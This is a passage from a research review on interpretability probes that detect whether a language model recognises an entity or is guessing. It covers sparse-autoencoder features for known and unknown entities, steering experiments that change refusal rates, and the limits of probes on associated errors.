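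*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up with 12 models, tested whether recognition is a matter of degree. Its new dataset had 1,200 real Polish names spread over ten levels of popularity. In models with extra training on Polish, probe scores rose with a name's Wikipedia page views (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which lack that training, the correlation was at most 0.11. In the two Polish models that could be compared with the models they were built from, the extra training had raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. This suggests that the probe detects how much text about a subject a model was trained on. Even so, detectors that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

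### How recognition controls refusals

A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs of knowledge in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They called a player, film, city or song known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and for the film *20 Angry Men*.

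Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Later parts of the model normally retrieve facts about a subject by attending to its name, and the "unknown" feature reduced this attention.

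Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predicted wrong answers when the model did not refuse. The best one, in an earlier Gemma model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about a well-known subject, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and the model answers. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them strongly enough, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed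 that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. A detector that treats recognition as knowledge would misclassify that answer as known.

Whether a model acts on the signal depends on its training. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once. Given the same questions, Gemma 4 12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, but also for 7 of the 42 famous ones. In the follow-up, Brzezinka changed this model's hidden states along a single direction associated with familiarity. Moving them towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and moving them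 the other way lowered refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to zero. The new answers about unknown subjects were guesses, since the change made the model more willing to answer without giving it any new knowledge.

### Different traces of recall and guessing

If recall and guessing use different computations, researchers may be able to tell them apart by disrupting the model at different points. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of a person's name, then restored one part of its internal activity at a time to see which part brought back the original answer.

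For recalled facts, the decisive activity was in the middle layers at the last token of the name. For uncertain guesses, it was in late layers at the end of the prompt. For confident answers about invented people, no single position was decisive. Blocking the flow of information from the name lowered the probability of recalled answers by up to 80% but had little effect on the answers about invented people. This may be partly because some of those answers depended on a phrase such as "was born in" rather than on the name.

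A small classifier trained on the results of these disruptions distinguished recalled facts, uncertain guesses, habitual answers and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But the habitual answers all concerned invented people, while the recalled facts concerned real ones. The classifier may have learned to recognise real people, so we can't assume it would identify a habitual answer about a real person that happened to be correct.

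Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied errors about real subjects in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has learned a strong link between him and the city. Other errors, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of a little-known woman, barely depended on the name.

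In Llama 3 8B, a probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave 0.86 and 0.49. Some of this gap comes from the sorting, because the researchers counted errors as associated if they depended on the name the way correct answers do. But the hidden states for the names, which the sorting did not use, were also about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers. Associated errors also had most of their probability on a few answers, so a model is more likely to repeat them, and consistency checks also had trouble detecting them.

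Associated errors made up only 16% of the model's errors overall, but about 29% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and about 1% for those with the fewest. A test set full of obscure names will therefore make a probe look better than it would on questions about well-known people.

Training the model to refuse had the same weakness. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

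Saynova and colleagues found that confident guesses produce different internal activity from recall, while Cheang and colleagues found that some errors produce almost the same activity as recall. These results are compatible because the model has no information about an invented person but a great deal about Obama. Internal activity can show that a model is retrieving something about the subject, but it shows much less reliably whether that information answers the question.

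### Labels, access and hard cases

Probes need access to hidden states, which users of the leading commercial systems don't have. The studies above mostly used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and few tested models that reason at length before answering. In reasoning models, the hidden state at the end of the question comes before most of the computation that leads to the answer.

The near-perfect scores in the Bielik study also come from an easy comparison between very famous people and people who don't exist. The probe scored 0.82–0.91 on obscure and invented athletes. Probes do worse on other hard cases, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied and the strong surname correlations that Wang and colleagues created.

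Even with full access to a model's internal activity, researchers have trouble labeling the examples used to train a probe. If they train it on right and wrong answers, default guesses that happen to be right are grouped with known answers, so the probe learns to classify both as knowledge. Questions about invented people are reliable examples of ignorance, but there is no equally reliable source of examples of knowledge. Using questions about famous people for that purpose may produce a probe that detects fame rather than knowledge.
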